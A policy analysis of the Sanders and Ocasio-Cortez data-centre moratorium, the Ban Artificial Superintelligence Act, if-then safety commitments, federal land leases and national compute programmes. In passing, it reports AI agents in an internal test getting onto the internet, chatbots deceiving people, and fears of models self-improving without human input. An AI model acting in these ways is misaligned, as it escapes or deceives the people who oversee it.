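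Twenty megawatts is about 2% of the capacity at New Carlisle. The test based on power and cooling applies regardless of what the machines are used for. El Capitan, a government supercomputer for nuclear-weapons research in California, draws about 30 megawatts and is liquid-cooled, so its next upgrade would apparently have to wait too. Computers reserved for AI safety research are not exempt either.

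From the day the bill became law, nobody would be allowed to "commence or proceed" with building or upgrading an AI data centre. The word "proceed" covers work already under way, so crews would have to leave half-finished buildings at Abilene and Fairwater. "Upgrading" probably covers new chips in old buildings, since the bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks. It is less clear whether an owner could replace a failed chip.

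**What would end the halt.** Congress would have to pass one or more laws to "ensure" all of the following:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families' health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- policies prevent AI from displacing workers;
- the American people share in the wealth that AI companies generate;
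- new data centres don't raise consumers' utility bills;
- they don't worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject them;
- they receive no government subsidy;
- they create union jobs with strong labour standards.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress would therefore decide whether the conditions had been met, which would otherwise be a hard question for a court. This also means that the list of conditions would have little legal force against a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The binding part is the default, which keeps construction frozen until both chambers and the president agree to end the moratorium or Congress overrides a veto.

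Only the condition on approval before release is a safety requirement in the sense used here. It applies to all AI products, whatever their size or capability, so a photo-sorting app would need approval just as a frontier model would. But it does not cover training, the security of weights or the reporting of incidents. When Sanders argued in September that companies were losing control of AI, his main example was the July breach in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. This happened during a test inside the company, so a rule on product releases would not have applied.

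The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering topics including financing, water, energy, emissions, cooling chemicals, noise and wages. The Secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to check this information. The reports would not have to cover which models a company trains, how much compute it uses to train them or how well it protects their weights, so the inspections would not check these either.

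**Exports.** The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. This is partly a response to the worry that building would move abroad. Read literally, the ban would cover almost every country. The EU AI Act, for example, has no general requirement for government approval before release, or any rule that data centres create union jobs. To receive these exports, American allies would have to pass laws that the United States had not yet passed. The export ban would also outlast the moratorium, because the termination clause covers only the halt on construction.

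### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause what it calls advanced AI.

The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A critic could argue that the best current models already meet that definition. By the day the bill was introduced, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The alternative test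 covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". It isn't obvious how a regulator would establish that a model has those capabilities without taking a serious risk.

Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reports. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Existing chatbots can deceive people, so the ban's scope would largely depend on how the regulator interpreted "deceive". On self-modification, Casar is specifically worried that AI models will build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

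The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. European regulators presume high-impact capabilities at the same threshold, but they allow developers above it to continue training. On the assumptions used earlier for Abilene, the finished campus could perform that much computation in about seven hours. DeepSeek's V3 used roughly a third of that amount, so the pause would not have covered it. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated some of these problems, since a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence could adjust the threshold as the technology advances, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

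The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment. They would also have to give the department's Secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The Energy Secretary would see far less under the moratorium bill.

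Creating a department takes time. Homeland Security opened about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies and their staff. A department of AI would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies also want, and then write rules from scratch. The bill sets no fixed end date for the pause. A president could prolong it by delaying appointments or end it quickly by issuing minimal rules.

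Under the bill, certain company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Wilkins adds that employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. In their release of 3 September, the sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

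### Stopping buildings or stopping training

| | Data-centre moratorium | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Construction and upgrades of AI data centres | Development of models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; superintelligence permanently |
| What continues | Training and inference on existing chips | Construction, and much of the use of existing models |
| What ends the halt | A new law that expressly terminates it | A staffed department with rules in place |
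| What follows | Approval before release for all AI products | Charters for developers and approval before deployment of advanced models |
| Penalties | No fines or prison terms for builders | Prison, forfeiture and loss of the charter |

The moratorium would leave developers with all the compute they have now, and they would get more out of it each year. Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months allows a rough calculation. If hardware stood still for two years and that trend continued, the same chips could do what would previously have taken

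2<sup>24/8</sup> = 8 times as many.

Using the slow and fast ends of Epoch AI's range gives answers from about 3 to 28. The true figure might be lower, because researchers need compute to discover better methods and would have less of it than they planned. Developers could also shift chips from serving users to training. A halt on data centre construction would probably slow capability growth a good deal, but it would not stop that growth, and it would put no safety duty on anyone until Congress passed a further law.

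The superintelligence bill has roughly the opposite gap. It would stop the large training runs, but companies could keep adding chips during the pause, and this compute overhang would be ready to use the day the pause ended. If Congress passed both bills, it would close both gaps but delay AI's benefits much more.

### Objections to the design, and the sponsors' replies

The bill would lift the moratorium only once its safety condition and seven others, which have nothing to do with whether a model is safe, had all been met. If Congress passed an excellent law on testing and approval but still let states give data centres tax breaks, construction would stay frozen. A senator who wanted models tested but disliked the union clause would have a reason to vote against the whole package. Bundling could also weaken the safety rule, because companies desperate to resume building would press for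 the least demanding version of each condition, and a hurried Congress could interpret the word "ensure" loosely.

Ocasio-Cortez says that AI surveillance by the immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and higher electricity bills all happened "because of the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI". This explains why she wants laws on each subject, but not why progress on one should wait for the rest. A more practical defence, which the sponsors don't offer, is that unions, environmental groups and people worried about extinction may only be able to pass a bill together. Her office's account of the House version puts less weight on extinction than the Senate release does, referring to "long-term economic and social stability" instead of "the future of humanity".

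The lack of an end date is easier to defend. If companies knew that construction would resume in 18 months whatever happened, they could wait, and Congress would lose most of its leverage. But without an end date, a deadlock over subsidies could keep the halt in place for years, long after anyone had a safety reason for it. Congress could instead set a date on which the moratorium lapses unless renewed, but that would again let the industry win by blocking legislation.

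Casar and Sanders have answered the broader objections to their superintelligence bill. Casar replies to critics who fear for medical progress that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Other critics reject a domestic pause without an international agreement, but the sponsors point out that the bill would make such agreements American policy and support them with export controls. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Sanders, when accused of alarmism, said he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel" while his children and grandchildren were at risk.

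The sponsors' most effective reply is to cite the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not make it safe, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A company that meant its promise has little ground to object in principle to a law that enforces it. It could still object to this bill, because each company promised to stop when its own models became too dangerous, while the bill would stop every developer above a fixed amount of compute.

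### Moratoria in towns and states

Congress has not paused the building of new data centres, but more than 100 communities have paused or banned it, according to Sanders's office. The office also reported in March that 12 states were "pushing forward" with proposals for statewide moratoria. It had an interest in a high number, and its count of communities doesn't distinguish a pause of a few months from a permanent ban. The state proposals may never become law.

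These measures are weak evidence of demand for AI safety law. Towns and counties usually act through their land-use powers, which let them weigh noise, water, traffic and the look of a place. A flat ban like Lordstown's sets no condition for a developer to meet, so better testing or better protection of model weights would not lift it. A town that did ask for proof of model testing would have no staff able to judge it, and a developer might well persuade a court that the demand had nothing to do with zoning. Unlike a local moratorium, which normally covers only the site, the Sanders bill uses a halt on construction to obtain a safety requirement, federal approval of AI products.

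Local halts on data centres could still influence safety law indirectly. If enough communities refused them, companies might accept federal safety rules in exchange for a federal right to build. Companies might equally offer cheaper electricity and quieter fans, which would cost them much less and satisfy many objectors but leave the models untested.

### Congress after the November elections

Sanders and Casar said in September that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress, and Democrats have now won both chambers. Wilkins reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda "on day one". Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, attacked Republicans for letting the industry "run wild", though that falls short of supporting a ban. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats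 will back the bill.

Later in November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity could lose control of it. Ansari responded that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Hinton had recently said Congress had "maybe a year". Wang's statement is harder to dismiss as an outsider's view because his company is building the technology, though neither his statement nor Hinton's proves there is a deadline.

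The timing is bad for Ansari. Republicans control Congress until 3 January 2027, when every bill that has not passed expires. Both halts would then need new bill numbers, committee hearings and votes. If Congress passed them, they could still be vetoed by President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House if every member voted, and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium had ten supporters, including her, when she introduced it.

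Testing has more cross-party support than a halt. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companies could keep building data centres during the testing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

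## The case for attaching safety conditions to each stage of expansion

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is an example of a middle position. Supporters of this position accept that capacity will grow, but they want a developer to get its next lease, loan, shipment of chips or permission to train only once a stated safety measure is in place.

A company facing a safety condition can end its wait to expand by doing the safety work, so it has a reason to spend money on security and testing as well as on lobbying. No company could end the Sanders moratorium this way, even if it guarded its model weights perfectly.

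People who disagree about the danger can also agree on conditions. Someone who doubts that any model will ever help a novice make a biological weapon can still accept a rule about models that do, because they expect the rule to impose almost no burden.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a stated safety measure must be in place once a model reaches a stated capability or size. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of his examples is a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help.

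To write such a rule, a legislator must settle four things. The trigger is the test result or amount of compute that starts the duty. The measure is what the developer must then have, such as protection that would stop a criminal gang from copying the weights. The lead time is how long the developer needs to put the measure in place. The consequence is what the developer may not do without the measure, such as continue training or release the model.

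A rule that requires a safety measure once a model crosses a threshold needn't mention how long the measure takes to put in place, but developers' ability to comply depends on it. If a developer learns that its model has crossed the threshold, and the measure takes nine months, the developer must either stop for nine months or break the rule. The large laboratories have made voluntary commitments of this kind, which they are free to change.

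### When the work has to start

Suppose a rule requires a safety measure for any model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs or more. The measure takes nine months to prepare, and the largest training runs grow fivefold each year. That growth rate is plausible because *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) cites a doubling every six months in the training compute of notable AI systems since 2010, which is fourfold growth a year.

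In nine months, or 0.75 of a year, training compute grows by a factor of 5<sup>0.75</sup>, about 3.3. The developer must therefore start work when the largest run reaches

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ 5<sup>0.75</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs.

If growth speeds up to tenfold a year and the developer still starts at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the largest run will pass 10<sup>27</sup> after a little over six months. It will have reached about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> by the time the measure is ready.

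Late testing does similar damage. If evaluators take three months to confirm that a model has reached the starting point, the measure arrives three months late. At fivefold growth, the largest run will by then be about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. To allow for the delay, the developer has to start earlier:

| Growth in training compute | Start for nine months' preparation | Start if testing takes three months more |
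|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Fivefold a year | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Tenfold a year | 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A cautious government would use the lowest figure. If growth turned out to be fivefold and the tests were done promptly, the developer would have started about eight months too soon. That would waste some engineers' time, a small loss compared with a stalled training run or an unprotected model.

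Better training methods shorten the warning further. The concern is usually a level of capability, and 10<sup>27</sup> is only the compute needed to reach it with today's methods. If that requirement halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for past years, then compute adjusted for better methods grows by 5 × 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about fourteenfold, a year. Work should then start at roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

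The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but a developer's next large model may take ten times the compute of its last, so there might never be a training run between 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations to serve as a warning. Construction plans can provide an earlier warning. Under the assumptions used before for Abilene, a campus equivalent to one million H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days. Anyone who sees the plans for such a campus knows, often a year or more before it opens, that somebody will be able to train a model past the trigger there. A government could therefore require the measure by opening day instead of waiting for a training run to provide the warning.

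### What a government can withhold

A condition works only while the company still needs something from whoever imposes it. How long that lasts depends on what the government is offering.

**Public money.** Trump's Executive Order 14318, as published in the Federal Register, provides for loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. An agency could make any of this support conditional on secure model weights or tested models. With a loan, the agency has some leverage until the borrower repays. Once it has paid a grant in full, it can only try to recover the money, so it keeps more leverage by paying in instalments. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 let the Commerce Department reclaim a chip maker's grant if the company greatly expanded advanced production in China within ten years.

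Tax incentives are weaker, because a company that meets the statute's criteria can usually claim them without negotiating. The largest builders may also decide they can do without subsidies. But the Trump administration evidently thinks money can buy compliance, since it has threatened to withhold broadband funds from states over their AI laws.

A government that buys computing already has contract terms it can use. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that federal contracts typically require security controls, incident reporting and audit rights. A contractor that gives false information risks liability for fraud and exclusion from later contracts. The government also regains leverage whenever a contract comes up for renewal. These terms mostly protect the government's own information, though, and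 a supplier could meet them without testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, so a government can place duties on those providers. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues proposed that providers check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute for AI, as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering. They expected this to affect only a handful of customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office.

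A government could go further and forbid providers to start a very large training run until the customer had produced a safety case. A provider can enforce this rule during the run by cutting the customer off, but not once the customer has copied the finished weights elsewhere. Providers may also be reluctant to cut customers off, since large customers are valuable, and Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic. Google trains its own models on its own chips, so no outside provider could check them.

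The US Commerce Department can refuse to license exports of advanced chips unless the buyer accepts its terms. In January 2025 it issued a framework under which approved companies could ship chips to data centres in many countries without a licence for each sale, if they met standards for physical, network and personnel security. The Trump administration announced in May, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework.

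The new administration has nevertheless attached its own conditions. In November 2025 it allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Such terms are mainly meant to keep the chips out of Chinese hands. A licence could also require the buyer to test models before releasing them.

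Once the chips have arrived, the department can no longer block their export, but it can refuse to license the next generation. That is a serious threat to a buyer whose chips will be outdated in about five years. It doesn't apply to domestic data centres such as those in Abilene and New Carlisle, which need no export licence.

### Biden's conditions for federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He wanted private companies to build "frontier AI data centers" on federal sites, and attached safety and security terms to the leases. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, defines such a centre as one that could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best models of its time in performance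 or in the compute used to develop it. Because that standard changes as models improve, it would not have become outdated as the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold has.

The timetable was very short:

- By 28 February 2025, the Defense and Energy Departments would each identify at least three suitable sites, if possible.
- By 31 March, they would invite proposals, with 30 days to reply.
- By 30 June, they would announce the winners and the framework for the leases.
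- By 1 January 2026, the winners would aim to start construction.
- By 31 December 2027, they would aim to have the sites working at full capacity.

Each applicant would describe the frontier training it proposed to do at the site and submit a security plan, including rules on who and what could enter. It would also submit plans for finance, construction, labour standards and the eventual dismantling of the facility. The departments would then judge proposals on sixteen criteria, one of which was "safety and security measures". The order gave that criterion no special weight, so an applicant with a mediocre security plan might still have won on finance or experience.

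Section 4(h) required the contracts to bind the company to technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which explicitly covered model weights. The Commerce Department would identify the standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, which at the time tested advanced models for the government.

A company that owned or operated a frontier data centre on federal land would also have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess national-security and other significant risks. The agreement would cover any model developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site. It would therefore have applied to a model trained on private land but later served to users from a federal site, which a rule on training runs could easily miss.

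Other terms required regular joint assessments of what the models meant for national security, and reports on who was investing. The government could exclude investors on security grounds. Developers would also have to sell the government access to their models for national-security work at market rates or better.

The rest of the contract was mostly about the site and the project's economics. The company would need enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. It would have to pay for everything from environmental reviews to transmission lines, and plan to rent spare compute to small firms. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) lists ten terms in all, including one on buying or preparing to use American-made chips.

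As an if-then commitment, the order had a clear trigger and a fairly specific security measure, and companies would have had most of three years to prepare. Its evaluation term required the developer to cooperate with testing but did not say what would happen if the tests showed that a model could help someone build a weapon. The agreement with the institute might have filled that gap. The two departments could also leave out any term they judged inconsistent with national defence or the public interest.

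The companies would have got little in return. They would have paid a fair market price for the land, and a developer who found a willing landowner elsewhere could have avoided every condition by building there.

### The revocation and the later leases

Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 with a single sentence in Executive Order 14318. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes the old order for its "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". That description fits the clean-power terms reasonably well, but the revocation also removed the terms on guarding model weights and testing models, which were neither DEI nor climate requirements.

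Officials had begun planning without the safety terms even earlier. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) invited companies to comment on 16 possible sites. The department kept its goal of starting operation by the end of 2027. The lease terms mentioned in the request covered costs and liabilities, and none of its questions on design, contracts or collaboration were about testing models for risk. The day after the revocation, the department chose four of the sites, according to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025).

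One of them is Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. The Department of Energy said in *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* that it would judge offers on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for getting permits. In July 2026 it selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus. The published terms deal with electricity, and call for more generation and storage than the campus needs so that the project can supply the regional grid. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected completion date.

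Another is the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads. In July 2026, the NNSA picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre there. Any deal is subject to "safety and security evaluations" (NNSA, 2026), but at a nuclear site these probably cover the project and not the AI models.

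The armed forces have asked for more in return for their land, mostly for their own benefit. The Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the data-centre company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and began exclusive negotiations with both, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that in exchange for each lease, the Army will receive part of the computing power, to use for weapons systems and decision-making. The Air Force offered land at five bases and asked for payment, for plans to protect local energy and water supplies, and for first refusal on a site's dedicated power during a grid outage, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*.

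None of these announcements mentions a duty to test models or protect their weights. The leases may still contain one, since the Army and NNSA were negotiating theirs when they announced their choices. But these agencies had enough bargaining power to ask tenants for a share of the computing, so they could also ask them to test the models that run on it.

A safety term would also be harder to remove from a lease than from an executive order. Army leases can run for up to 50 years and give the government inspection rights, according to Doran and colleagues. If Biden's departments had signed leases with safety terms, revoking his order would not by itself have removed those terms, though Trump could have told officials not to enforce them. But under Biden's timetable, the departments would not have chosen the winners until five months after he left office.

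### Tiered access to British public compute

In 2022, the British government asked for advice on the country's future computing needs. In their August response, Heim and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed tiered review as a condition of giving researchers public compute, with more review for projects that received more. Public compute is scarce, so officials already have to choose between applicants. They could ask those who wanted the most to show that they had foreseen and reduced the risks of their models. Heim and Anderljung did not specify the number or size of the tiers.

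The operator of a public supercomputer can stop a running project but loses control of the finished model once the researcher downloads it. Heim and Anderljung therefore also recommended that the state host models behind an interface, so that researchers could use them without getting a copy and the operator could watch for misuse.

The government's review, published in March 2023, recommended an AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for researchers, but did not adopt the tiers. Whittlestone and colleagues, who included Heim and Anderljung, objected that the review gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. They proposed tiered access again, this time for the new resource. They also suggested that companies report training runs above a very high threshold, beginning with a voluntary pilot, and that the government might later require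 a licence. The government later built the resource.

It is doubtful that tiered access would have affected frontier models in its first years. Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the resource, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 40% of full speed it would need

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (5,448 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 4.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 530 days,

to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, even if nobody else used it.

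The case is stronger for specialised models. Biden's 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Isambard-AI could reach that in about 13 hours. Some dangerous models need even less compute. Heim and Anderljung describe scientists who told a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed some that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A review based only on the amount of compute would probably have missed that project, so applicants should also have to state what their model is for.

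### Are conditions too weak once the money is spent?

If a developer has already filled a campus with chips when its new model fails a security review, it will ask for a waiver, and everyone who has invested in the campus will support the request. A regulator who knows this may never dare to refuse.

A smaller penalty, such as holding back one model, is a more believable threat than closing the campus. A regulator can also make the expensive demands early, since walls, access controls and network design are much cheaper to settle before construction than after. It could also require a deposit that the company loses if it misses a safety deadline. American mining companies already post bonds to cover the cost of restoring land, and an AI developer could post one for security work.

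Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, a developer can proceed if the agency misses its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through without making a decision. If the rule instead required the agency's approval, models would be blocked until it acted. That would put pressure on Congress to pay for more staff, but it would also delay harmless models.

I think the best argument for attaching conditions to each stage is that a growing company keeps wanting new sites, more loans and newer chips, so a regulator that is too late to influence one campus can still set terms for the next. This approach stops working if expansion slows.

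The government withdrew the terms of Biden's order before any company had signed a lease or spent money under them, so the order doesn't test the objection. It failed because the next president didn't want it, and a president can discard conditions in an executive order just as easily when nobody has built anything.

### Do conditions slow building?

Safety conditions can delay construction, but the record on federal land suggests that other things cause much of the delay. The agencies dropped the model-testing term in 2025, yet Paducah is still due for completion more than three years after Biden's target. Doran and colleagues warn that building on federal land may be too hard and too slow to meet the industry's needs, because of environmental reviews, lease negotiations and the interests of tribes and neighbours. Fort Bliss is a partial exception, since the Army expects it to begin operating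 in fiscal year 2027, though Biden's target was for full capacity.

Of the terms in Biden's order, the site requirement for clean power looks the most likely to have delayed construction. Signing a testing agreement takes little time, and a company can prepare its security during construction. A measure that takes nine months adds no delay to a campus that takes eighteen, as long as the company starts early enough.

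Some measures take much longer. Protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services may need years of research before anyone can install it. If it took three years, then at fivefold growth the work for a 10<sup>27</sup> trigger would have to begin at

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ 5<sup>3</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs,

a size that OpenAI had probably passed with GPT-4 by 2023. If nobody started then, a government that insists on the measure today has to hold back the largest training runs until it is ready. For those runs, the middle position becomes a pause.

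## Whether postponed safety rules arrive: the record of national compute programmes

Building first and regulating later makes sense only if the regulation eventually comes. Several governments have promised both a large amount of compute and some kind of safety law, and enough time has passed to see how far they have kept each promise.

Ministers may promise a safety law and never publish a draft, or parliament may pass one with a distant starting date. The duties may also begin before the regulator can fine anyone. Below, a safety requirement counts as having arrived on the day companies must obey it. The delay before that day is measured from the announcement of the compute programme or, where private companies do nearly all the building, from the policy meant to attract them.

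### Britain's compute targets and its missing bill

Labour won the British election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025 a Labour contributor to LabourList quoted the promise in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* and pointed out that the government had not yet introduced a bill. The government still has not introduced one a year later.

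The compute programme moved faster. Of the £2 billion in its July 2025 roadmap, DSIT set aside more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it plans to switch on in 2027. One exaFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, here counted at the low precision that AI chips handle fastest. Isambard-AI provides most of the present 21, and on the assumptions used earlier it would take about 530 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Twenty times the capacity would cut that to

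530 ÷ 20 ≈ 27 days.

Nobody is likely to use the whole resource this way, because many researchers will share it and DSIT wants a mix of training and inference. A run of that size may also be ordinary by 2030. Still, if the programme succeeds, British public compute will become large enough to matter for rules on frontier models.

The AI Security Institute can use the compute DSIT guarantees it to run demanding tests, but only on models that developers choose to submit. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, the first time a developer had withheld a major model. By October 2026 the institute again had early access to major American models, but only because the companies had agreed to it.

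The bill has stalled for several reasons. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) reported that ministers were holding it back partly for the sake of relations with Washington. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts how a dispute over training on copyrighted work then dominated the final stages of a separate data bill. Hersey reported that in March 2026 the AI minister was still arguing that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that year, and by September his government had not published a bill either.

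Industry opposition only partly explains the delay. OpenAI has suggested that Britain needs AI-specific rules, with a central role for the institute. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the same, and in September it called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused".

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government is considering adding a duty to report incidents to a cybersecurity bill now in the House of Lords. Polo noted that the duty might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as a hospital or a power company, and not to the developer whose model caused it.

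Ministers have been quicker to set terms for data centres. On 28 October the government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), reports that the country has about 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds. Capacity would therefore have to at least triple in four years, but OpenAI has halted its British project.

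The Covenant sets five tests for data centres that want extra government help:

- They should pay the energy costs they create and support the grid.
- They should agree a plan to invest in the local area.
- They should limit their use of water and energy. For every 1.3 units of electricity a new site takes in, at least one should reach the computers.
- They should create jobs and apprenticeships and support British AI hardware.
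- They should "strengthen Britain's security".

The first four are site requirements or economic terms. A condition about AI models would fit only under the fifth, and even a strict one would not be a safety requirement as defined here, because the Covenant is voluntary. A developer that ignores it misses out on a faster grid connection and, at the most important sites, permission to run on gas turbines while waiting. Since a grid connection can take years, a faster one is a valuable reward, and the government could offer it in return for model testing as easily as for apprenticeships.

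At the end of November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He created a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will pursue the agreement while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At home, Burnham asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but they can decline both the request and the offer.

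### Europe's two timetables

In the European Union, the law came before the largest compute programme. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Six months later, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories". The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) provided for up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. They would join a network of smaller "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that serve researchers and start-ups. The EU had selected 19 of these smaller sites by October 2025.

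The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, less than six months after the gigafactory announcement. The Commission's power to fine those developers followed a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Anyone who trains a large model in a gigafactory for sale in Europe will therefore have safety duties from the start. If the chips matched an H100 and ran at 40% of full speed, one gigafactory could reach the Act's threshold for extra scrutiny in

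10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10<sup>5</sup> × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

An exception for models made solely for scientific research may cover some of the work in the smaller AI factories.

The Commission kept to the August 2025 date despite pressure to delay. That July, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no stop the clock". The code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties, came out about ten weeks late, only three weeks before the duties began. Most of the leading American developers signed it. Meta refused but still has to obey the Act.

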